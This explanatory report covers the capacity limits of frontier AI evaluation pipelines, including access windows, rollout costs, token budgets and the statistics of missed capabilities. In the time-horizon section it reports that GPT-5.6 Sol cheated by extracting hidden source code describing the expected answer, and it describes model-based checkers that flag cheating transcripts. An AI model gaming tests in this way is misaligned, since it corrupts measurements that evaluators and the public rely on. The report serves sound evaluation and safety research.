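# Capacity limits of evaluation pipelines for frontier AI models

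## How a frontier model is tested and where capacity runs out

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers test them for abilities that could lead to serious harm, like helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. External evaluators, including some government institutes, test many of the same models. An evaluation pipeline is the chain of steps from getting access to a model to making a decision based on its test results. Its capacity is the amount of testing it can finish in the time allowed, given its computing power, tasks and staff. No pipeline can run every test that might matter, so each runs only a sample, which may fail to reveal something the model can do. This kind of false negative is called a missed capability.

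Early tests of language models were short. GLUE, a 2019 benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method), tested whether a model could recognise a grammatical sentence or the mood of a text. Evaluators now ask models to browse the web, write software or attack a computer system, and the record of one attempt can fill dozens of pages, according to AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025). AISI, the AI Security Institute, is a UK government body that tests frontier models. Its *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that evaluations are getting longer and more expensive, while quicker release cycles leave less time to run them. Some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

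### From access to a decision

Suppose a developer has nearly finished a model and plans to release it in three weeks. Testing can begin once evaluators can send the model requests and get answers. The developer decides when external evaluators can start, which version of the model they get, and how much text they may send through the API (the interface through which one program calls another). A model ready for release has training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests, and an evaluator learns little from a refusal about whether the model has the ability. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), AISI therefore asked for a "helpful-only" version, without the training to refuse, and for the means to switch off safeguards and to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen material). The model may also change while the tests run. Some developers test an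 earlier snapshot and then use automatic measurements to check that later changes stayed small. These checks are not yet reliable, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on its members' practices. A changed model can therefore mean a second round of tests.

Evaluators also have to choose which capabilities to test for. They start from threat models, which describe how a given harm could come about and what a model would have to contribute. If specialists think a lack of laboratory skill is what stops novices from making a pathogen, evaluators test how well the model can guide a novice through laboratory work. Developers use the same reasoning to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer or regulator requires added safeguards. One example from the Frontier Model Forum is the ability to help people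 with basic technical training create and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. An ability that appears in no threat model gets no test of its own, so coverage (the share of relevant capabilities, models and conditions that anyone has tested) is limited early on by what the threat modellers foresee.

Each capability on the list needs tasks. In cybersecurity, a common format is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a target computer system. For weapons, evaluators cannot test the dangerous act itself, so they build a harmless proxy and need specialists to judge whether success on the proxy predicts success at the real thing. Open-ended questions need a written marking scheme, and people must also attempt the tasks if the team wants to compare the model with humans. Little of this fits into a pre-release window,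 so AISI designs, reviews and approves its evaluations, including draft reports of the results, before it connects the new model. This saves days during the window, but it also means that evaluators test a new model with tasks designed around older ones. That is a problem if the new model has an emerging capability, meaning one that earlier models lacked or showed too rarely to measure.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The team tries out prompts and settings and builds a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. It also sets a token budget, which limits how much text, counted in tokens, the model may read and write on a task before the software stops the attempt. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, list published cases in which adding a missing tool raised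 performance by more than 10%. Elicitation is hard to prepare in advance because prompts that suit one model may not suit the next. It also requires separate tasks for tuning and scoring, because a team that tunes its setup on the tasks it later scores will overestimate the model. Elicitation often falls short of what users will do after release. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that evaluators may give a model less computing, fewer attempts or weaker tools than it will realistically have in use.

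Evaluators then run the rollouts, each of which is one complete attempt by a model at one task, including all its steps and tool calls. The model writes a message, calls a tool such as a command line, receives the output and continues. In the cyber tests AISI analysed, an attempt ended when the model submitted the right flag, filled its context window (the text it can take in at once) or used up 2.5 million tokens. A model may succeed on one try and fail on the next, so evaluators repeat each task. They report either the average share of successes or "pass@k", the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in k rollouts.

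Grading turns each rollout into a score. A program can check a flag or run a piece of software's tests. For written answers, a second language model often applies the experts' marking scheme, after the evaluators have calibrated that model against marks from human experts. Grading errors can also hide an ability. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

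A score doesn't show how the model reached its result. That is recorded in the transcript, a log of the task instructions, the model's messages and reasoning, its tool calls and their results. AISI researchers went through 6,390 transcripts from cyber tests and found that one model had refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. The pass rate counted those refusals as failures, so it could not show what the model was unable to do. People cannot read that many transcripts, so evaluators increasingly use other models to search them. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a tool in which three reviewer models score each transcript and the software combines their scores.

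After testing, developers compare the results with their capability thresholds and may add safeguards, restrict access, delay the release or order more tests. Many separate the people who run the assessments from those who make the go/no-go decision, so that the testers feel less pressure from the project. Developers and institutes also publish results, which outsiders use to judge the model. Ziosi and colleagues caution that a capability assessment measures what a model can do, which is only one part of the risk it poses. Missed capabilities matter because the decision often depends on a negative result. A developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards usually argues that the model failed at some step a malicious user would need, and the strength of this argument depends on how well the testers tried to make the model succeed.

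### Scarce inputs and multiplying demand

An evaluation pipeline needs calendar time, compute (or API quota, for outside evaluators), suitable tasks and expert labour. The scarcest of these limits how much it can test, and adding more of the others does not raise that limit. For example, a team with plenty of compute but no good biology tasks can rerun its existing tasks, which makes the existing estimates more precise but doesn't cover anything new.

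An invented example shows how fast demand grows. A team wants to test 3 versions of a model on 10 test suites of 100 tasks each, and to repeat every task 5 times:

3 × 10 × 100 × 5 = 15,000 rollouts

If each rollout takes 2 hours and 100 run in parallel, the 15,000 rollouts take 300 hours, or 12.5 days without a break. At $10 each, they cost $150,000, though real prices vary widely. One more model version adds 5,000 rollouts, and one more suite adds 1,500.

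A team that can run C rollouts at once, each lasting d hours, can finish T × C / d of them in a window of T hours. If each rollout costs c dollars, a budget of B dollars pays for B / c. The smaller number is the limit. In two weeks (336 hours), the invented team has time for 16,800 rollouts but money for only 15,000, so its budget is the limit. If the developer halves the API quota, so that only 50 rollouts can run at once, the limit falls to 8,400 and $66,000 stays unspent.

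Raising the token budget tenfold lets each of the 15,000 rollouts run ten times as long. If every rollout used its full allowance, and time and cost grew in proportion to tokens, the bill would be $1.5 million and the running time 3,000 hours, about four months. The real figures would be lower, because many rollouts end early when the model solves the task or gives up. If 9,000 ended at about their old length and 6,000 ran to the new limit, the bill would be $690,000 and the running time 1,380 hours, still more than eight weeks. All of the extra money would go to attempts that the old budget would have cut off, which is where one would expect to find a missed capability.

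A team that has only the original $150,000 can afford 1,500 rollouts at the new full length. It could cut each suite from 100 tasks to 10, which would reduce coverage. Or it could keep 50 tasks per suite and run each one once, but a single run will usually miss a success that occurs on one try in five.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) ran six models on 398 tasks from five benchmarks, with five rollouts per task under each of two conditions. This required 23,880 rollouts, each with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens.

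Labour runs out even sooner if people have to read the transcripts. Many transcripts in the AISI collection were longer than 10,000 words, and reading 10,000 words takes about 40 minutes at 250 words a minute. At 40 minutes each, 15,000 transcripts would take one person 10,000 hours, or 250 working weeks.

### Three ways to miss a capability

Some capabilities go untested because they were not in the threat model, the tasks were not ready, or the evaluators had the wrong version of the model. Inferring these capabilities from the tests that did run is risky. AISI found that performance can vary greatly from one area of cybersecurity to another, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of low capability in the rest. Such inferences are also open to sampling bias, a systematic error that arises when the tests run are not representative of those that could have been run. Evaluators tend to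 run tests that are ready, cheap and easy to grade automatically. If models do better or worse on these tests than on the missing ones, the average score will be too high or too low, and repeating the same tests will not correct it.

Other capabilities get too few repeats or too small a token budget to show up reliably. Having few repeats mostly adds random error. The measured success rate is right on average, but an ability that works one time in fifty will probably score zero, which someone may mistake for inability. More repeats reduce this error. A small token budget is worse because it cuts off some tasks far more often than others. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that, in cyber and software tasks, the tokens a model needs rise with the time a skilled person would take. A fixed budget therefore stops the longest tasks first. Even if the task list looks balanced,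 the full attempts may come mostly from the shorter tasks, which is sampling bias within a single suite. If the success rate is still rising where the budget ends, the score is only a lower bound.

AISI described a plan to run quick automated evaluations first and follow up worrying results with expert work that can take weeks. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, but if the quick round misses a problem, the closer look that might have caught it never happens. The institute listed how far light tests can replace more intensive ones as an open question.

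The last kind of miss happens after testing, when a model shows an ability in a transcript that nobody reads. An agent may get through most of a difficult attack, fail at the final step and receive the same zero as one that never got started. Kirgis and colleagues make this point about pass/fail scores in general. This kind of miss can happen even when the sample of tests is good, and more rollouts would only add more unread transcripts. Evaluators can address it by reading the transcripts or by using a grading scheme that gives credit for partial progress.

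Several kinds of evidence bear on how much these failures matter. Cost and access records show what evaluators had the money and access to test, but not what they missed. Probability models give the chance that a test of a given size misses an ability of a given frequency, if their assumptions hold. Experiments that vary the budget for the same model come closest to showing cause and effect. Re-analyses of recorded results can show how many tasks were needed, but only for abilities that someone had already measured. Coverage data show which tests were never run. Forecasting studies and trials of automated search help assess whether evaluators can find new abilities early. Case reports document particular misses but not how common they are. Policy documents record what developers and regulators have committed to test, which may differ from what they do.

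## What tests cost and how long evaluators get

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) runs AI agents through nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, and tracks what the runs cost. HAL spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts with nine models, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). That is less than $2 per rollout, but it paid for only one run of each model on each benchmark. A single run can mislead, since performance on τ-bench, a customer-service test, can drop from 60% on one run to 25% when the agent has to succeed in all of eight runs. Running the whole HAL sweep eight times would cost about $320,000 if each sweep cost as much as the first. HAL has since paused its testing of new models to work on reliability.

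Other tests range from a few dollars to thousands:

| Test | One evaluation | Cost | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | One language model on 42 sets of questions | $85 to $10,926 | API fees; openly available models needed 540 to 4,200 hours of processor time instead |
| GAIA | One agent on all tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 | Model usage, before discounts for repeated text |
| MLE-bench | One agent, one attempt at each of 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 | $2,700 of processor time, the rest API fees |
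| PaperBench | One agent replicating 20 research papers | About $9,500 | API fees, processor time and grading by a model |
| HAL | Nine models on nine benchmarks | About $40,000 | One run of each pairing |

These figures cover computing and grading. Salaries, the work of building the tasks and any human attempts for comparison come on top.

Stanford's HELM dates from before agents, when a benchmark was a long list of questions. Running 30 models through it cost about $100,000, or roughly $80 per model for each set of questions. HAL costs an average of about $490 per model for each benchmark. The comparison is rough because the question sets and benchmarks differ in size, but it suggests that the same money now covers a much narrower range of tests.

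The most expensive run on GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, cost over 360 times as much as the cheapest. Part of the difference comes from the models' prices. Claude Opus 4.1 costs 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Small changes to the scaffold can also multiply the cost by ten. Spending more doesn't reliably improve the result. One GAIA agent cost $2,828 and got 28.5% of the tasks right, while another cost $1,686 and got 57.6%. High spending is therefore weak evidence that a team elicited a model's capabilities well.

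PaperBench shows how a tight budget can change what a test measures. The test asks an AI agent to reproduce the results of published machine-learning papers from scratch. With OpenAI's o1 model, API fees come to about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. Grading by a smaller model adds $1,320, and processor time adds a few hundred dollars. Grading with o1 instead would cost about $16,600, about twice as much as the attempts. OpenAI also made a version that costs about $4,200 because it skips running the code. It tests whether an agent can write plausible code for an experiment, but not whether the experiment works.

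For a developer that spends $50 million to $100 million on training a model, even $320,000 is less than 1% of the training bill. Hugging Face's article argues that academics, journalists and government institutes now run out of money before they reach their technical limits. Some outside groups get free tokens from the developers. METR, an external evaluator that studies how well AI agents work on their own, accepts no payment for its assessments. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have provided tokens. Free tokens cover much of the cost, but the developer decides how many to give.

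### Two prices for a cyber rollout

Published costs for one long cybersecurity rollout differ by a factor of several hundred. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives a cost of $3,000 to $5,000 per rollout on AISI's cyber range, a simulated network that the model tries to break into. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security firm Irregular, gives an average of about $10 per rollout and a maximum below $60.

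The higher figure comes from a short calculation. The range allows up to 100 million tokens per rollout, and van Adrichem and colleagues multiplied this cap by one list price per model, $30 per million tokens for GPT-5.5 and $50 for Claude Mythos:

100 × $30 = $3,000 and 100 × $50 = $5,000

AISI recorded the actual cost of its rollouts. It used a different set of cyber tasks, a cap of 50 million tokens, and models released in or before November 2025.

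The different caps account for a factor of two. Early finishes lower AISI's average further but don't explain its low maximum, because a rollout that never solves its task would normally continue to the cap. AISI's most expensive rollout cost less than $60. If it used all 50 million tokens, AISI paid less than $1.20 per million. At $1.20 per million, 100 million tokens would cost $120.

Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the price per token. At each step, an agent usually sends the model the full record of its work, so the model reads far more text than it writes, and providers charge less for reading. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, costs $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, and providers often give a further discount on text the model has just processed. A flat price of $30 or $50 ignores these differences. AISI gives no breakdown by type of token, so this explanation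 is likely but unconfirmed.

The $3,000 to $5,000 figure is best treated as a ceiling. AISI's figures are a better guide to actual costs, although newer models may cost more and rollouts on the range may be longer. Irregular's own costs, with a limit of 1,000 turns per rollout, ran from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest.

Cheap rollouts can still add up to an expensive evaluation. At $10 per rollout, running 100 tasks ten times each costs $10,000 per model. Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the token budget is very small, because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that still fail. AISI recommends looking for the low point to avoid overspending. Using the low point is reasonable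 for estimating what an attack would cost, but less so for finding missed capabilities, which may appear only in late, expensive successes.

### Long tasks and the work of checking them

Building good tasks can cost more than running models on them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes a client's request to Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation contractor EquiStamp. The client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws (zero-days). Canal said that to build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. These figures come from one contractor, but at those prices a single zero-day would cost more than the whole HAL sweep.

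Long tasks are also scarce. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the estimated time a skilled person would need. METR has agents attempt software tasks, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. If the suite has few tasks near that point, a handful of results can change the estimate substantially.

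In November 2025, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 170 tasks and found a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. To see how much longer a horizon the suite could measure, METR also calculated the horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent on every task, which came to about 10 hours. METR had very few tasks that would take a person more than 20 hours. It tried the model and an earlier version on two of these. Staff scored the ten attempts by hand, and all of them failed.

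Seven months later, METR could not reliably measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, because the model cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. If the same attempts count as successes, the horizon rises above 270 hours. If METR excludes them, the horizon is 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

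Counting cheats as successes would have raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon from 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes, a factor of 1.4. For GPT-5.6 Sol the factor is more than 20, so a decision about how to score a small number of transcripts can now affect the measurement more than anything else.

METR had a second model check 385 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rollouts for signs of cheating. It flagged 27, so staff had to read only those 7%, and they confirmed 14 as cheating. The same checker had caught 95% of a set of known cheats from other models. Staff also reviewed many failed attempts by an earlier version of the model and identified seven faulty tasks, some of which were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have. Excluding these tasks raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR cautions that this correction is heavily biased, because staff looked for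 faults only where the model had failed.

METR had no reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded from these that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on the developer's own results, which an external evaluation is supposed to check.

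New tasks may ease the shortage. METR and the research group Epoch AI have built MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model must recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. Some of the programs have tens of thousands of lines, and the best model scored 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But MirrorCode covers only one kind of work, and Epoch AI let models spend weeks at a time on it, longer than some external evaluators get with a model before release.

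### Days, weeks and shared connections

METR received an early version of GPT-4.5 one week before its release in February 2025. That April, METR published its results for OpenAI's o3 and warned that it had tested the model "in a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reported that METR expected more elicitation to produce higher scores. External evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

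Even these periods can overstate the useful time. According to METR's published log of its two-week evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR got access to an early version on 4 November 2025 and a second version on 7 November. METR learned on 11 November that the second version was final, and on 12 November that a bug might have affected it and that the tests should ideally be rerun. METR sent OpenAI a draft report two days later. Everything in the published report dates from after the bug warning, except results labelled as coming from the early version. METR also tried other scaffolds, including OpenAI's own, but could not finish a like-for-like comparison in time.

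In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They also said they had to share a single API connection with other testers. They soon reached the connection's rate limit, a cap on how much a user can send in a given period, and couldn't run large evaluations before release. A shared limit makes capacity hard to plan because one group's large test can use up what another group was counting on. Axios didn't say how many testers had this problem or which developers were involved.

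New models also arrive quickly. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. An evaluation of 20 business days would take four of those seven weeks. The index covers all developers, so no single one produces a new leader that often. The pace is hardest on evaluators such as AISI and METR, which test models from several companies and have to build new tasks between tests.

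More access doesn't help if evaluators don't have time to use it. In 2025 METR evaluated several DeepSeek and Qwen models without their developers' involvement, and no developer's release date limited its time. It still spent only about one workday on elicitation for each model, less than it had spent on some earlier models, and said that other scaffolds might draw out much better performance.

Some evaluators have gained deeper access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final model, a version it calls "railfree", the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own scaffold. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026 to assess their most capable internal models, using non-public information about how the companies used them. One METR researcher also spent several weeks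 inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for misbehaviour, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising for risks from misaligned models than tests tied to one release. Regular assessments also give evaluators more control over their timetable. METR's access is consistent with the complaints in Axios, since a well-known evaluator may get more access than others.

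Evaluators' accounts of their access can be biased in two directions. They have an interest in asking for more time, which could lead them to exaggerate the problem. They may also complain less than they would like to, because they depend on the companies' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because developers grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR says that it did not change its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information.

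### What wider access would involve

Charnock and colleagues separate three things that people often lump together as "access": what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access without saying exactly what that means, though it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. To make such requirements concrete, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. Each includes everything in the level before it:

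| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | Sending requests and reading answers and reasoning; a helpful-only version; filters that evaluators can switch off | Main topics in the training data, standing instructions to the model, a list of safeguards, short statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 ("grey-box") | Fine-tuning; control over how the model picks each token; the probabilities it assigns to tokens | How the developer ran its internal tests; the model's tools and settings in use | At least 20 business days |
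| AL3 ("white-box") | A full view of the model's internal computations; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines | A detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which falls short of even the lowest level. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no developer that gave external evaluators more than 20 business days, and no case of external evaluators using white-box methods on a closed model.

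Deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation period. If evaluators see the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, they need fewer repeats to estimate how often it answers correctly. The saving is probably smaller for agents, whose success depends on thousands of tokens and on what their tools return. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary requests miss, but it takes time. Charnock and colleagues therefore don't treat depth of access, information and time as interchangeable. A team with three days can't read hundreds of pages of internal test reports.

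Wider access also creates security risks for the developer. A helpful-only model could assist a malicious evaluator with a real cyberattack. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and white-box access could let someone reconstruct parts of the model. An evaluator that works for several companies might accidentally pass one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the model on the developer's servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and recording what they do.

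Those precautions take staff time, and developers may lack people with the right experience or have none to spare. Someone must negotiate the terms, set up the accounts, supervise the work and answer questions. Longer evaluations can delay a release and give the model more time to change during testing. Charnock and colleagues think common standards and a dedicated contact person would reduce the burden. They draw on practice in other industries but don't estimate the cost, so it is hard to judge whether a developer could offer AL2 to five evaluators at once.

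They also argue that longer windows make evaluators more likely to find hidden capabilities. This is plausible because a team with extra weeks can fix broken tasks, improve its scaffold and repeat uncertain results. But invoices and access logs aren't enough to determine whether more time would have changed a particular finding. METR expected that o3 could score higher, but this was an informed guess by people who had used the model, and a low score after one week might have stayed low after four. To find out, evaluators would have to record their conclusion at the end of a short window, continue testing the same version with the same staff for several more weeks, and compare the two results. Even then, the answer would depend on how they used the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, another month of the same rollouts would probably have produced more disputed successes, whereas a month spent building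 long tasks that are hard to cheat on might have narrowed the range of 11 to 270 hours.

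## What probability models say a limited test will miss

Invoices and access logs show how many attempts an evaluator could afford. A short calculation turns that number into the chance of a miss. Suppose a model can do something dangerous but succeeds in only a fraction p of its attempts. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that one outcome tells you nothing about the next, these probabilities multiply. The chance that all n attempts fail is

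(1 − p)^n

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied this formula to eight suites of harmful prompts. AdvBench, a widely used suite, has 520 prompts, and the largest has 2,100. The table adds two smaller tests because evaluators often run an agent only a few times per task.

| True success rate | Chance of a miss: 5 attempts | 100 attempts | 520 attempts | 2,100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
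|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 37% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | over 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 81% | 37% |

An evaluator who sees no successes in n attempts doesn't know the success rate p, but can set an upper limit on it. The usual limit is the rate at which n attempts would still produce no successes 5% of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a medical paper, calculates this limit for side effects by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the upper 95% bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no successes in 520 attempts, the upper bound is 0.57%. The exact formula is better for very small samples, and gives 45% after five failed rollouts.

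Even a low upper bound on the success rate may be too high. If 0.57% of attempts succeed, a malicious user who makes 1,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once. Bounding the rate of much rarer behaviour directly takes a huge number of attempts, so some researchers extrapolate from the tail of a smaller sample.

The number of clean results needed also depends on how bad a mistake would be. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator considers harm rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely, and thinks that releasing the worse model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator should ask for 915 clean prompts before release. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the number rises to 9,204.

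The success rate p depends on the elicitation and scoring as well as on the model. If a better scaffold raises p from 1% to 10%, the number of attempts needed to bring the chance of a miss below 5% falls from 299 to 29. Kaur therefore recommends a positive control, in which evaluators run the same procedure on a model known to have the ability and measure how often the procedure finds it. Kaur also warns against counting dependent attempts separately, so 100 prompts from an expert who adapts each one to the last reply count as one trial.

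### New tasks or more repeats

If a model always solves 5% of the possible tasks in some field and never solves the rest, an evaluator who tries 100 random tasks once each has a 0.6% chance of missing the ability (0.95^100). An evaluator who spends the same 100 attempts on 10 random tasks, running each ten times, has a 60% chance of missing it (0.95^10), because the nine extra runs of each task add no information.

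Average scores show the same effect less starkly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score, a measure of its random error, into a part from the choice of tasks and a part from differences between runs. With n tasks and K runs of each,

variance = (variance between tasks + variance between runs / K) / n

Running each task more times reduces only the variance that comes from randomness between runs of the same task. In Miller's example, the tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A second run of every task reduces the total variance of the average score by a third, and unlimited runs would reduce it by only two thirds. Doubling the number of tasks halves the total variance. With the same spread of success rates, 1,000 attempts give a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of 1.6 percentage points if they cover 1,000 tasks,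 and 3.2 points if they cover 100 tasks ten times each.

New tasks help less if they resemble the old ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error was three times as large. Kaur gives a rough correction for grouped prompts. With 25 similar prompts per group and a correlation of 0.1 within groups, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean result rises from 0.57% to about 2%. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) reports that even the usual corrections make a score look too precise if the tasks come from only two to ten sources, and it uses earlier results to estimate how much sources differ. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against error bars like Miller's for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, which includes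 many agent tests.

Some repeats are still necessary. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, had nine models do 20 office tasks and compared the database before and after each run to find unauthorised, irreversible changes. In the development data, 13 pairings of a model and a task caused such damage at least once, but a single run of one of these pairings would show no damage 80% of the time on average. The true figure may be higher, because most pairings got only 8 to 32 runs, which may have been too few to reveal the ones that cause damage very rarely. The most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, caused damage in 5 of 32 runs on one task. At that rate, eight runs would all be clean about a quarter of the time.

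Repeating tasks also shows how far to trust a score. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* that running each task once can give exactly the right average, but can't show that it is right because nobody knows whether a second run would agree. With a budget of 1,100 runs for 880 coding tasks, they run every task once and a random 220 a second time. The confidence interval (the range of plausible scores) was narrower on average than with random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 31%. For a team that wants both coverage and a check on its precision, this method is a better default than repeating every task equally often.

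### One budget, many abilities

Suppose a team can run 1,000 attempts and every ability it tests for has a success rate of 1%. With 10 abilities, each gets 100 attempts and the chance of missing any given ability is 37%. With 50 abilities, each gets 20 attempts and the chance is 82%.

If the model has all of the abilities, the team can still expect to find more with the wider test: 9 of the 50, compared with 6 of the 10. The first few attempts at an ability add more to the chance of finding it than later ones do, so spreading attempts out raises the expected number of discoveries. But it also makes each negative result much weaker evidence that the ability is absent. A wide test with few attempts per ability is useful for warning that a model has some of the abilities, but a developer that wants to argue that its model lacks a particular ability needs to make many attempts at it.

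Having both is expensive. To bring the chance of a miss below 5% for each of 50 abilities, the team would need 299 × 50 = 14,950 attempts. At $10 each, the average AISI paid per rollout in its cyber tests, the attempts would cost about $150,000. If the model had all 50 abilities, the team would still expect to miss two or three.

Stopping early saves some of this money. Suppose five of the 10 abilities have a success rate of 20% instead of 1%. If the team stops testing an ability after its first success, these five take about 25 attempts in total. The other five can then get 195 attempts each, and the chance of missing any one of them falls from 37% to 14%. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) similarly recommends stopping once a score is precise enough and moving the effort to rare events and to tasks at the edge of a model's ability.

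### False alarms

A test can also indicate an ability or an increase in danger that isn't there. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95^20). *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives this figure and puts the chance for 100 tests above 99%.

The risk of a false alarm depends on the kind of test. A model that finds a long random flag in a computer system almost certainly did not guess it, though it may have cheated. False alarms are more likely when a second model grades written answers, or when evaluators compare two models whose scores vary from run to run.

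The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, here 5% / 20 = 0.25% for each. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but *Context-Aware Testing* (2024) notes that such corrections make misses more likely. If errors are normally distributed and the test looks only for increases, a test that detects a real increase in danger 80% of the time at the 5% level would detect it only about 37% of the time at 0.25% with the same number of attempts. Getting back to 80% would take more than twice as many attempts.

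A milder standard limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this rate for methods in which one AI model searches for patterns in another's behaviour. Without a correction, 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false. Spending half of the same budget on checking the candidates brought the rate down to about 10%, but lost 36% of the true discoveries on average.

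In safety testing, missing a danger is usually worse than raising a false alarm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends lenient corrections in studies of how much AI helps people cause harm, and reporting both corrected and uncorrected results. Evaluators can also keep the 5% level and retest whatever raises an alarm. The probability of a false alarm in both tests is 0.25%, the same as under Bonferroni, but a real increase passes both tests 64% of the time, compared with 37% under Bonferroni. Retesting adds little work because 20 tests produce only one false alarm on average, but it needs new tasks, since a broken task can produce the same error twice.

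### A formula for rising danger

Everything so far concerns a single model at one point in time. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) examines how well a set of tests keeps up as models become more dangerous.

The probability models use a single scale of danger, y. Each test looks for one level of danger, and tests above an AI model's true level, Y, detect nothing. The test sensitivity, r(y), is the rate of detection per unit of danger around level y. A sensitivity of 0.5 over one unit gives a 39% chance of at least one detection (1 − exp(−0.5)). Evaluators estimate the danger as the highest level that any test detects.

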